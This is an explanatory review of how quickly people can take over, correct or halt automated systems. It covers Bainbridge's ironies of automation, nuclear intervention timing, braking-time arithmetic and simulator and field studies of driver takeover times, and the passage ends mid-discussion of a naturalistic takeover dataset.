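# Human intervention time and override effectiveness in automated systems

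## The time an intervention needs and the time it has

Human intervention in an automated system is any action by which a person takes over, corrects or halts what a machine is doing. For example, a driver takes back the steering of an automated car, an operator shuts down a reactor, a worker presses the stop button on a conveyor, or an engineer kills a program that is sending faulty orders to a stock exchange. Designers and regulators count on such interventions to prevent accidents, but an intervention works only if the person notices the trouble, responds correctly and gets the machine to stop or change course before harm occurs. Researchers in road safety, process engineering, aviation, machinery and computing have all studied this sequence, though they tend to time different parts of it.

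### Why automated systems keep a person

The usual starting point is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants and includes some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge noticed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to automate them away, but still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which nobody planned as a job. Other reasons for keeping people are that automating some modes of operation costs more than the product justifies, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems without them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds a more favourable reason. Engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, but few of their usual remedies (training, procedures, automation itself) would work without it. Bainbridge makes the narrower point that written procedures cannot cover every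 possibility, so plants rely on operators to fill the gaps.

Automation erodes the manual skill a person needs to intervene, because that skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made the output oscillate around the target. After a long period of monitoring, a former expert may perform like a novice when something is already wrong and controlling the process takes more skill than usual.

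The person also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has had no such preparation and must either act on minimal information or spend time catching up. Closer monitoring does little to help, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automation can also shorten the time available. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault holds the readings near normal, so the trend may not become visible until it is too late to reverse.

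Bainbridge drew on other people's studies to explain why intervention might be slow, but did not measure how slow it is. For cars, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues wrote in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (2018) that there was still no concrete evidence for the common view that automation leaves drivers less able to respond in time. Part of the difficulty was that researchers meant different things by "out of the loop".

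Merat and colleagues propose defining a driver's place in the loop by physical control and monitoring. Monitoring means understanding how the situation will develop, which takes more than looking at the road. A driver who has physical control and is monitoring is in the loop, and one who has handed over physical control but still monitors is on the loop. Anyone who is not monitoring is out of the loop, including a person who is steering while thinking about something else. Merat and colleagues treat these three states as levels of engagement along a continuum. The idea also applies to plants and software, where a person who is out of the loop no longer follows what the automation is doing closely enough to act at once.

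How closely a driver must pay attention depends on the system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which provides the car industry's common vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises it and watches for hazards. The driver must step in immediately whenever necessary, possibly without any prompt, because the system cannot recognise some events. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set conditions. The person in the driver's seat does not have to supervise, but must respond to a *takeover request*, a signal to resume control. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing the request.

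These are descriptions of roles. In SAE International's example, someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A Level 2 design assumes that the driver is on the loop, but whether the actual driver is on the loop is an empirical question.

### From warning to halt

An intervention starts when the person detects a warning or an abnormal sign. The person then diagnoses what is wrong, decides what to do and acts on the controls. After that the machine needs some *stopping time*, which runs from the stop command to the end of the hazardous motion or activity. If harm arrives at a fixed moment, the condition for success is:

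detection + diagnosis + decision + action + stopping time < time budget

The *time budget* is the time between the warning and the moment when the automation can no longer handle the situation or harm occurs. Plant engineers also use a longer interval, the process safety time, which starts at the fault. Adding up the times for each step is a simplification, since steps can overlap. For example, a driver may move a foot towards the brake while still working out what is ahead.

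Nuclear regulators express the same condition in clock times. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), begins at T0, when the plant needs a safety system to operate. At T1 the operator receives an indication of this. By Tp the operator has detected and diagnosed the problem and planned a response, and by Tc has carried it out. T3 is the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state, which the plant reaches at T4. The operator succeeds if Tc comes before T3. The operator does not know about the problem between T0 and T1, so a slow alarm leaves less time to respond, and measurements of human response do not include this delay.

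ONR expects designs to get through roughly the first 30 minutes after T1 without needing an operator. This figure is a design rule, not the result of an analysis of how long operators take. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to err just after a sudden event, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand what is going on. Bainbridge had earlier based the choice between human and automatic response on how quickly a process fails. A person can shut a process down if it can safely run on for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A process that fails within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that they should not build the process. For failures between these two speeds, heavily practised manual responses may gain some time.

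How much a person has to do in the time available also depends on the type of intervention. In a *takeover* the person continues the task, so a driver who takes the wheel has to understand the traffic well enough to keep driving. An *override* is any human action that replaces, corrects or ends what the system is doing. It includes takeovers, but also smaller actions such as cancelling a single trade, after which the automation may continue. An *emergency stop* is a manual control whose only purpose is to halt a hazardous process, and using one can require very little diagnosis. ONR gives the example of a crane driver who is already engaged in the lift and would respond to any of a few obvious faults by stopping. Inspectors might accept a claimed response time well under 30 minutes in that case. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a person or an automated system has to stabilise it.

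### An obstacle 150 metres ahead

Take a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that detects a stationary obstacle 150 m ahead. Suppose that it can brake at a constant 6 m/s² and that nobody steers around the obstacle. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m

That leaves 75 m to cover at full speed, so braking must begin within 75 / 30 = 2.5 seconds of detection. If the car spends half a second confirming that the object is real and sounding a takeover request, the driver has two seconds to look up, recognise the obstacle, decide to brake and press the pedal hard.

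There is a trap in applying the inequality here. Braking from 30 m/s takes 5 s, and the unbraked car would also reach the obstacle in 5 s, so adding the full stopping time seems to show that even an instant response comes too late. But the deadline moves once the car slows down. It covers the last 75 m at an average of 15 m/s and gets there later than it otherwise would. The right amount to subtract from the original 5 s is the time those 75 m would have taken at full speed, 2.5 s. For an obstacle at distance d, a speed v and a deceleration a, the latest moment to start braking is therefore:

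d/v − v/(2a)

The table gives this limit for other speeds and detection distances, still with braking at 6 m/s².

| Speed | Braking distance | Limit if detected at 100 m | Limit if detected at 150 m | Limit if detected at 200 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33 m | 3.3 s | 5.8 s | 8.3 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 75 m | 0.8 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
| 40 m/s (144 km/h) | 133 m | cannot stop | 0.4 s | 1.7 s |

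Speed enters the formula twice, because a faster car reaches the obstacle sooner and also needs more room to stop. Going from 30 to 40 m/s cuts the limit for an obstacle detected at 150 m from 2.5 s to 0.4 s, which is too short for almost any human response. At 30 m/s, every extra 30 m of detection distance adds one second. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 3 m/s², the braking distance at 30 m/s becomes 150 m, which leaves the driver no time to respond.

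A short delay past the limit can make the outcome much worse. If braking begins at 2.6 s, 72 m remain and the car hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. If it begins at 3 s, half a second too late for a clean stop, the crash is serious, with an impact speed of about 13 m/s. Late braking is still much better than none, since the unbraked car would hit at 30 m/s. ONR recommends that analysts of nuclear plants check for this kind of cliff edge by varying the timings and seeing whether a foreseeable delay changes the outcome.

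### Why averages mislead

The time a driver needs to intervene varies with the driver and the situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten drivers would need the following times from detection to braking: 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 3.5 and 5.0 seconds. Two of them would exceed the limit of 2.5 s and hit the obstacle. A designer who compared only the average, 2.2 s, with the limit would miss these collisions.

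Suppose the detection distance also varies, so that the car detects the obstacle at 130 m half the time and at 170 m the other half. The average is still 150 m. The limits become about 1.8 s and 3.2 s, which still average 2.5 s. Four of the ten drivers brake too late at the shorter distance, and two do at the longer distance. The chance of a collision rises from 20% to 30%, although neither average has changed. A designer needs to know the probability that the time needed exceeds the time available, and this depends on how much both times vary.

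The long tail in the invented list is realistic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on *takeover time*, the time from a takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Published mean times range from under one second to almost twenty, and the distributions are typically right-skewed, with a minority of drivers needing much longer than the average. A time budget based on the mean gives those drivers too little time. In the invented example, the car would have to detect the obstacle at 180 m to give nine of the ten drivers enough time, and at 225 m for all ten.

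The two sides of the inequality also influence each other. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which longer time budgets generally went with longer takeover times and better driving, while tight budgets can produce fast but poor responses. It would therefore be a mistake to compare takeover times measured with a 10 s budget against a 2.5 s limit. When budgets are very long, drivers can mistake the early request for a false alarm. The review proposes an adaptive budget equal to the predicted takeover time for the driver and situation plus a buffer. This seems sensible, but it still needs testing, and it requires good predictions for slow drivers in particular, who are presumably the hardest to predict.

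A driver who is out of the loop is likely to be slow both to notice a problem and to understand it. Long delays at one stage of an intervention therefore probably come with long delays at the next, which makes the slowest interventions take longer than they would if the delays were independent.

### Steps that fail outright

Every driver in the example above eventually braked. In practice, a person may miss the warning, misread it, choose the wrong response or press the wrong control, and the machine may keep running even after a correct command. The chance of a successful intervention is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, each being the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. The figures below are invented, and the last one reuses that example's two late drivers in ten.

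| Step | Chance of success, given that all earlier steps succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person notices the warning | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The person diagnoses the problem correctly | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The person chooses the right action | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The person carries it out correctly | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| The machine responds to the command | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| All of this finishes in time | 0.80 | 0.63 |

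Each step succeeds at least four times in five, but the intervention as a whole has a *probability of failure on demand* of 0.37. This is the safety engineering term for the chance that a protection fails when it is needed. Cutting the stop mechanism's failures tenfold, by raising its reliability from 0.99 to 0.999, would raise the intervention's chance of success only from 0.63 to 0.64. Allowing enough time for nine drivers in ten would raise it to 0.71.

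Extra time might have a larger effect than that, since people who are less rushed may also diagnose better, which would change several rows of the table together. The effect might also be smaller, because, as ONR warns inspectors, available time is never the only influence on how operators perform and may not be the main one. The other influences ONR lists include task demands, interface design, procedures and training.

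The conditions in the middle column are easy to overlook when combining rates from different studies. Suppose 90% of all participants in an experiment choose the right action. Some of the other 10% probably chose wrongly because they misdiagnosed the problem, so multiplying the 90% by a separate success rate for diagnosis counts their errors twice and makes the intervention look less successful than it is. The opposite error is to take a rate from participants who were told what was wrong and present it as the success rate of the whole intervention.

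## How long drivers take to regain control

Researchers have often used driving simulators to measure how quickly people take over from an automated car. Most studies report takeover time, which does not include the manoeuvre that follows, so a driver who takes over quickly can still crash.

### A typical experiment

In an early study, *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator of a three-lane motorway. The simulated car steered, changed lanes and overtook on its own at up to 120 km/h. The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless they received a takeover request. Participants did a visual search task, half on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console, and a score graph encouraged them to concentrate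 on it. The researchers designed these conditions to create a worst case, in which the driver is out of the loop.

After about 14 minutes on average, a car ahead that had been blocking the participants' view swerved away and revealed a crash in their lane. At that moment, a tone sounded and an icon appeared in the instrument cluster. Half of the participants had 5 s before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had 7 s. They could either brake or go around it using the middle lane, which was empty.

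Gold and colleagues counted a driver's input as deliberate only once the steering wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal had travelled 10% of its range. This excludes accidental movements, since drivers usually nudge the wheel when they grab it and may press the brake slightly when they move a foot onto it. Steering movements below the threshold only stabilise the car, and lighter braking hardly slows it. Many later studies adopted these thresholds, and Liang and colleagues use them in their definition of takeover time.

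When drivers had 5 s to respond, those who braked did so after 2.06 s on average, and those who steered did so after 2.27 s. With 7 s, the averages were 3.10 s and 3.65 s. Liang and colleagues list mean times to the first input, whether braking or steering, of 2.10 s and 2.89 s respectively for the 5 s and 7 s conditions. So drivers with two extra seconds used about 0.8 s before acting and kept 1.2 s for the manoeuvre.

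A car travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² must start braking 2.8 s before it would otherwise hit the obstacle. Drivers therefore have 2.2 s to start braking after a 5 s warning and 4.2 s after a 7 s warning. Among drivers who braked, those in the 5 s group did so with less than 0.2 s to spare on average. Those in the 7 s group reacted later but had an average of over a second to spare.

Gold and colleagues also had a comparison group drive the same road manually, with no warning. In the 5 s version, these drivers responded 1.23 s after the wreck came into view, a little over half the time the automated group took. However, this average comes from four people, after the researchers excluded one who had changed lanes before the wreck was visible. The main experiment was also small, with 28 participants in the final analysis, whose average age was about 28.

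### An average of 2.72 seconds

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of takeover time, with 4,556 participants in total. Most of the studies tested several conditions, which gave 520 mean takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s and averaged 2.72 s.

The mean takeover time of 2.72 s is an average of the means from 520 experimental conditions, so it depends on what researchers chose to test. At the fast end, participants in one experiment took 0.87 s to brake when they saw a red stop sign. The slowest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60 s countdown. A few measurements also fit the definition of takeover time only loosely. In 34 conditions there was no takeover request, so timing started when the hazard appeared, and some studies counted a button press as the driver's response.

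Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways to find out what makes takeovers faster or slower. They first compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment that differed in one respect, such as whether the driver was holding a device. Averaging these differences across experiments gives good evidence of cause and effect, but each average comes from only 4 to 17 studies. They also looked for correlations across all 520 means. This uses far more data, but the studies differ in many ways at once, so a correlation may reflect some other difference between them.

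Their third analysis was a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It includes a separate error term for each study to account for unrecorded differences between studies. The model predicts the logarithm of the mean takeover time, so each factor changes that time by a percentage. For example, holding a device adds about 26%, whatever the starting value.

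The model predicts 2.15 s for an urgent situation in a Level 3 car with a sound warning, where the driver is doing a visual task with their hands free and has no other road users to consider. Each entry in the last column of the table shows the prediction after changing one of these conditions.

| Factor | Difference within experiments | Average across all conditions | Model prediction, against 2.15 s |
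| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More time available | +1.35 s | 3.95 s at low urgency, 2.25 s at high urgency | 3.43 s at low urgency |
| Device in the hand | +1.33 s | 3.61 s with, 2.54 s without | 2.71 s with |
| Visual task | +0.29 s (hands free) | 2.89 s with, 2.49 s without | 1.95 s without |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not analysed | not analysed |
| Sound in the warning | −1.41 s (against visual only) | 2.80 s with, 2.33 s without | 2.66 s without |
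| Vibration in the warning | −1.41 s (against visual only) | 2.35 s with, 2.79 s without | 1.80 s with |
| Other road users nearby | +0.49 s | 2.93 s with, 2.67 s without | 2.58 s with |

Warning sounds make takeovers faster, according to both the comparisons within experiments and the model, which allows for differences between experiments. A simple comparison across all the conditions is misleading because drivers who heard a warning took longer than those who did not. Experiments with Level 3 cars used sound more often, and Level 3 drivers are slower for other reasons, since they do not have to watch the road and usually have something else to do.

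### Warnings and secondary tasks

Drivers may respond slowly to a purely visual warning because they may be looking elsewhere. This raises the slowest reaction times much more than the average. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, describes an experiment in which distracted drivers often noticed a visual-only request late. The 95th percentile of reaction times, the value that only one response in twenty exceeds, rose from 5.6 s to 20.1 s. The paper recommends warnings that use several senses at once. A sound alone could also go unnoticed by someone wearing headphones, although Jarosch and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this.

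Beyond that, the design of the warning seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues found that warnings indicating where the hazard was did not reduce average takeover time, though such warnings might still help drivers choose a better manoeuvre. They suggest that effort would be better spent on preparing and training drivers than on inventing new signals.

A handheld device slows drivers because they must put it somewhere before they can steer. In one experiment that Jarosch and colleagues review, participants read a scientific article on a tablet. When they had to steer, those holding the tablet took 2.8 s on average and those with a mounted tablet took 2.25 s. When they had to brake, the difference was only 0.2 s, presumably because braking does not require free hands. Body position can matter as much as a device. In an experiment on real roads, drivers who had been reaching into a bag on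 the back seat took 5.1 s on average, compared with roughly 3 to 3.6 s for drivers who had not turned around.

Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between the handheld tablet and the console screen. This was probably a limitation of the experiment, since their sample was small and a number of later studies did find a difference.

Tasks that occupy the mind but leave the eyes and hands free have no consistent effect on takeover time. Jarosch and colleagues suggest that a demanding conversation or memory task may keep drivers from working out what is happening on the road, but may also keep them alert during a long, uneventful drive. In one of the experiments they review, drivers on a phone call braked sooner than drivers with nothing to do. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of auditory or cognitive tasks on average takeover time.

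### Practice and age

Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions, many published average times are shorter than a car owner is likely to achieve. An owner whose car rarely needs help might face the first real takeover after months of uneventful driving. Participants in an experiment also tend to expect something to happen. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, for instance from the weather, the traffic or the regular timing of requests.

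Simple reaction times lengthen with age, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time when they compared groups within the same experiment, even though six experiments compared groups with quite different average ages, such as 20 and 70. Age was also not significant in their mixed model. Only the correlation across studies suggested that older participants took over more slowly, and it was weak (r = 0.22). That correlation may reflect differences between the experiments, because studies with older participants used high-fidelity simulators more often and involved less urgent situations.

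The missing age effect has several possible explanations. Takeovers take seconds, while age differences in simple reactions are much smaller, so they could be hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues point out that older drivers may be more cautious and therefore take over promptly even when there is no hurry. They may also become less absorbed in a secondary task. If this is right, an age difference could appear in some situations and not in others. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who were reading and had plenty of time took 3.61 s if they were young and 4.33 s if they were old. Another experiment they cite used urgent situations and found no significant difference. Hardly any of this research includes people over 80, so it does not show that age never matters.

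### When there is no hurry

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied how long drivers take to resume control without time pressure, in routine transitions such as leaving a motorway at a planned exit. Twenty-six people used an automated car in a simulator, either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper, and resumed control when the car prompted them. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the participants were between 20 and 52 years old, the simulated speed was 70 mph, and they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 s to take back control.

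Jarosch and colleagues report that in non-urgent takeovers, drivers took a median of 4.6 s to regain control if they had been monitoring the system and 6.1 s if they had been reading. The monitoring drivers took about twice as long as the average driver in Zhang and colleagues' urgent conditions, which is hard to attribute to distraction because they had nothing else to do. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, gives the difference from urgent takeovers as a median of 2.1 to 3.5 s, depending on what the driver had been doing.

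Zhang and colleagues explain this by borrowing a distinction from research on ordinary braking between how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they are motivated to. Drivers with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust their seating position before touching the controls. Measured takeover times therefore partly reflect drivers' choices, which the time budget influences. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies and found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 s for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 s. In each case, the mean was about 40% to 50% of the time budget.

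This proportion does not hold for longer budgets. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 s took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s to take over, so the increase levelled off. Another experiment found practically no difference between budgets of 4 s and 7 s. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator papers in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* and again found that takeover times rose with the budget.

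Drivers generally take longer to act when they have more time, so a mean of 3 s from an experiment with a 7 s time budget does not prove that drivers need 3 s. They generally use only part of each additional second before acting, so an earlier warning still leaves more time for the manoeuvre.

A slower takeover can be safer. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, Sekadakis compared a basic display with an interface that combined visual, auditory and haptic cues. With the richer interface, drivers noticed the request sooner but took longer to take over, and they had fewer near-collisions. For planned handovers, a car can issue its request in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested such requests and found the largest benefits among female drivers and drivers who waited for the final command before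 responding.

### What the newer reviews add

Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, analysed 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving with a meta-regression. This is a regression in which each data point is a result from a study, so it resembles the cross-study parts of Zhang and colleagues' analysis. The equation, which Sekadakis gives in his dissertation, estimates the mean takeover time in seconds from ten variables. The main coefficients are:

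| Change in conditions | Estimated change in mean takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| The car alerts the driver | −4.08 s |
| Head-up display | −0.93 s |
| Each additional second of time budget | +0.11 s |
| Each additional year of average age | +0.03 s |
| Level 3 instead of Level 2 | +0.31 s |
| More traffic, per step | −0.68 s |
| Urgent takeover | +2.32 s |

The alert has by far the largest effect. A longer time budget lengthens takeovers here too, but only by about 0.1 s for each extra second. The age coefficient implies that a group of 65-year-olds would be about 1.4 s slower than a group of 25-year-olds, which comparisons within experiments do not support.

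The last two rows conflict more directly with the earlier evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were faster in urgent situations and slower when they had to consider other traffic. In the meta-regression, both effects have the opposite sign. One possible reason is that urgency and time budget overlap heavily. Since the equation includes both, the urgency coefficient reflects only what time budget does not explain. With ten variables and 51 studies, this remainder could easily depend on a few unusual experiments. The two analyses may also have coded urgency differently.

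In an experiment that Liang and colleagues include, young drivers without a secondary task took 2.58 s to regain control in light traffic, 3.32 s in medium traffic and 3.52 s in heavy traffic. Only the traffic changed, so this is better evidence of its effect than a comparison between studies, and it supports Zhang and colleagues. Sekadakis warns that the studies in his review define takeovers inconsistently and often do not report how much their measurements varied.

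Liang and colleagues identify 23 factors that influence takeover time, but do not calculate new average effects. They argue that no single takeover time applies to all situations, partly because these factors interact. For example, a driver may be slow because of heavy traffic, a demanding task, or the combination of the two. They also compare takeover times with the time budgets of 5 to 15 s that researchers recommended after running their experiments. On average, takeover took 2.65 s and the recommended budget left another 6 s after it, so researchers evidently thought that drivers needed much more time than it took them to touch the controls.

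### Simulators and real roads

Almost all of these measurements come from simulators. L3Pilot (2020), a European project that tested automated cars, counted three studies on public roads and two on test tracks among the 129 studies. Participants in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so they may be less eager to respond quickly. Soares and colleagues found the shortest takeover times in simple experiments that had no secondary task and used low-fidelity simulators. But Zhang and colleagues found that simulator fidelity did not significantly affect mean takeover time after controlling for other factors. They also grouped motion simulators with real cars, so their result does not show whether people respond differently on the road.

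In the largest set of real-road data, drivers took over much faster than the simulator average. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 s to 3.10 s depending on the manufacturer, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 s, less than half the 2.72 s in Zhang and colleagues' data.

What drivers were doing and how urgent the situation was seem to explain more of the gap between real cars and simulators than the simulator does, so it is too early to conclude that people are twice as fast in real cars. The drivers in real cars were presumably trained testers whose job was to watch the road, whereas many simulator participants were reading or playing games when the request came. Ordinary people who are busy with something else are slower on real roads too. In one study reviewed by Jarosch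 and colleagues, a hidden human driver imitated the automation. In undemanding traffic, participants took an average of 3.5 s to switch off the apparent automation if they had been playing Tetris on a mounted screen, and 5.0 s if they had been reading a magazine. These times run to the moment of switching off, which is not the same as a first deliberate input.

Some cars on the road give drivers almost no time to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 s before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 s. Both figures are shorter than the shortest of the 520 mean takeover times. Only a driver who was already watching and had seen the problem coming could have responded in time, and that driver would have had little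 need for the request.

### Drivers who fall asleep

A sleeping driver first has to wake up, and waking brings a period of impaired thinking known as sleep inertia. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied this with 24 people in a simulator in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*. Participants were told to sleep no more than four hours the night before, and they came to the laboratory in the evening. In three of the drives, they had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep in a seat reclined to 45 degrees while the car drove itself. In another drive, they had to stay awake and listened to a podcast.

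When the request came, the seat moved upright, a warning tone sounded and a voice announced that the automation would end in 30 s. Participants were told to take control as soon as possible within that time by pressing a button on the steering wheel. After 30 s, an alarm sounded and the car stopped.

Takeover times from this experiment are hard to compare with those from urgent situations. The participants faced an empty, straight road rather than an imminent crash, and the moving seat may have delayed them. They also resumed control by pressing a button, which may not have happened at the same time as their first deliberate steering or braking input.

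How long the participants had been able to sleep made little difference. The stage of sleep just before the request mattered more. Takeover times rose most clearly after the lightest stage. After deeper sleep, the increase was not statistically significant, but drivers made more errors once they were in control. The comparison between stages is uncertain because participants tried to sleep in only 72 drives. Tomzig and colleagues conclude that cars should avoid waking people from the deeper stages, or give them time to recover before they have to drive.

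Zhang and colleagues found that drivers resting with their eyes closed took 1.19 s longer to regain control than alert drivers without a secondary task, though few experiments tested this.

### How many drivers need more than ten seconds

Averages give only indirect information about the slowest takeovers. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (r = 0.82) between the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times, so conditions that slow the average driver usually also spread drivers further apart. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports an average of 3.98 s in a Level 3 car and a standard deviation of 1.85 s, but the slowest takeover lasted 16.30 s. (Its comparison of men and women found no significant difference.)

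A lognormal distribution is a common way to describe times like these. It assumes that the logarithm of the takeover time follows a normal distribution, which rules out negative times and produces a long tail on the slow side. If m is the median and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the share of drivers who need longer than t seconds is:

1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

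As an illustration, suppose that the median is 6 s, close to what Eriksson and Stanton measured for drivers who were reading, and that σ is 0.5. This σ is an assumption, but a plausible one. The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(σ²/2) times the median. Zhang and colleagues estimated this ratio as 1.123 from 14 studies that reported both values, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.48.

For a time budget of 10 s, ln(10/6)/0.5 is 1.02. About 15% of a standard normal distribution lies above that value, so about 15% of drivers would need more than 10 s, although the median time would be 6 s and the mean 6.8 s. The same calculation gives the following shares for other time budgets.

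| Time budget | Share of drivers who need longer |
| --- | --- |
| 6 s | 50% |
| 8 s | 28% |
| 10 s | 15% |
| 15 s | 3.3% |
| 20 s | 0.8% |
| 30 s | 0.06% |

Making drivers' takeover times more alike would help more than making every driver slightly faster. Reducing the median from 6 s to 5 s would lower the share of drivers who take longer than 10 s from 15% to 8%. Halving σ while keeping the median at 6 s would lower it to 2%. This is a reason to prefer measures that mainly help the slowest drivers, such as adding a sound to a visual warning.

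The illustration's main weakness is that it treats each driver's takeover time as fixed. Some of the 15% would be drivers who took their time because they could, and who would have acted sooner in an emergency. Others would have missed the request or been asleep, and urgency would not help them until they noticed it. A distribution measured without time pressure does not separate these two groups. The lognormal distribution may also underestimate how often very slow takeovers occur. With the mean and standard deviation from the experiment on gender, it would produce a takeover as slow as 16.30 s only about once in 3,000 attempts, but the researchers observed one in roughly 300.

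Published distributions also tend to omit drivers who never respond. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers in some experiments did not respond, and that the reported means left them out because they had no takeover time. Suppose that 2% of drivers never respond and the other 98% follow the distribution above. With a budget of 20 s, the share who fail to take over in time would rise from 0.8% to 2.8%, and most of these failures would remain however long the budget was.

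## Driving after takeover, and what the car does when nobody responds

The danger usually continues after the driver takes control, because the driver still has to slow the car or steer it around something, perhaps with only a rough idea of what is nearby.

### Ready hands and an unready driver

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, split a takeover into two parallel processes. Drivers look up, put their hands on the wheel and move their feet to the pedals, which gives them *motor readiness*. At the same time, they take in the scene, work out how its parts fit together and choose an action. Drivers reach motor readiness quickly. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, they looked at the road within a second of the request and touched the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 s.

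The researchers tested this model in a moving simulator at the carmaker Daimler and collected usable data from 89 people. The automated car followed an SUV at 120 km/h while participants worked on a secondary task. After two easy takeovers, each with a time budget of 12 s, the SUV suddenly changed lanes 50 m before a broken-down vehicle. The automated car issued a takeover request and began to brake gently. Drivers who did nothing would have hit the vehicle after 4.9, 5.7 or 6.6 s, depending on the condition. Drivers could not steer around it because a convoy was passing on the left. The researchers had also switched off the car's collision avoidance, and expected that some drivers would not cope.

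The researchers had sorted the drivers into low, medium and high risk according to how they divided their gaze between the road and the task. High-risk drivers reacted late and more often inappropriately, but they reached motor readiness as fast as everyone else. A sensor that only detects hands on the wheel would have missed the difference between the groups. The researchers did not control how drivers divided their gaze, so those who rarely looked up may also have been worse drivers in other ways.

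*Is take-over time all that matters?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2016), a follow-up study, distracted drivers with everyday tasks (writing an email, reading the news, watching a video) and had them take over in situations that were not critical. Distraction had little effect on how soon drivers took the wheel or intervened, but it made their driving worse. Those who had been reading or watching a video strayed about 8 to 9 cm further from the centre of the lane. That is harmless on most motorways, so the experiment is better evidence that distraction impairs control than that it causes crashes.

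### Measures of takeover quality

The most common safety measure is *time-to-collision*, the time until a car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. It equals the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 m behind another and 5 m/s faster has a time-to-collision of 4 s. It is undefined when the gap is constant or growing. Researchers usually report the minimum during the takeover.

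Other measures describe how abruptly the driver acts (such as the maximum deceleration or steering angle) or how far the car strays within its lane. Some researchers also ask drivers how risky the takeover felt. In their review, Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators and found no agreed standard, which makes experiments hard to compare.

These measures can also conflict. A high minimum time-to-collision normally counts as good, but a driver can achieve it by braking very hard, which is uncomfortable and gives the car behind less time to react.

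### What happens on public roads

The largest recent source of field data is ADAS-TO, a dataset of everyday driving that Wang and Zhou compiled for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). It contains 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models, each covering the 10 s before and 10 s after the automation disengaged. All the cars carried software based on openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people can add to an ordinary car. In about two-thirds of the clips, the factory system was driving and openpilot only recorded.

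These are Level 2 takeovers, in which drivers mostly step in without a request, so Wang and Zhou aligned the clips on the moment of disengagement. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act while the system was still on. The median gap between that action and disengagement was 0.08 s.

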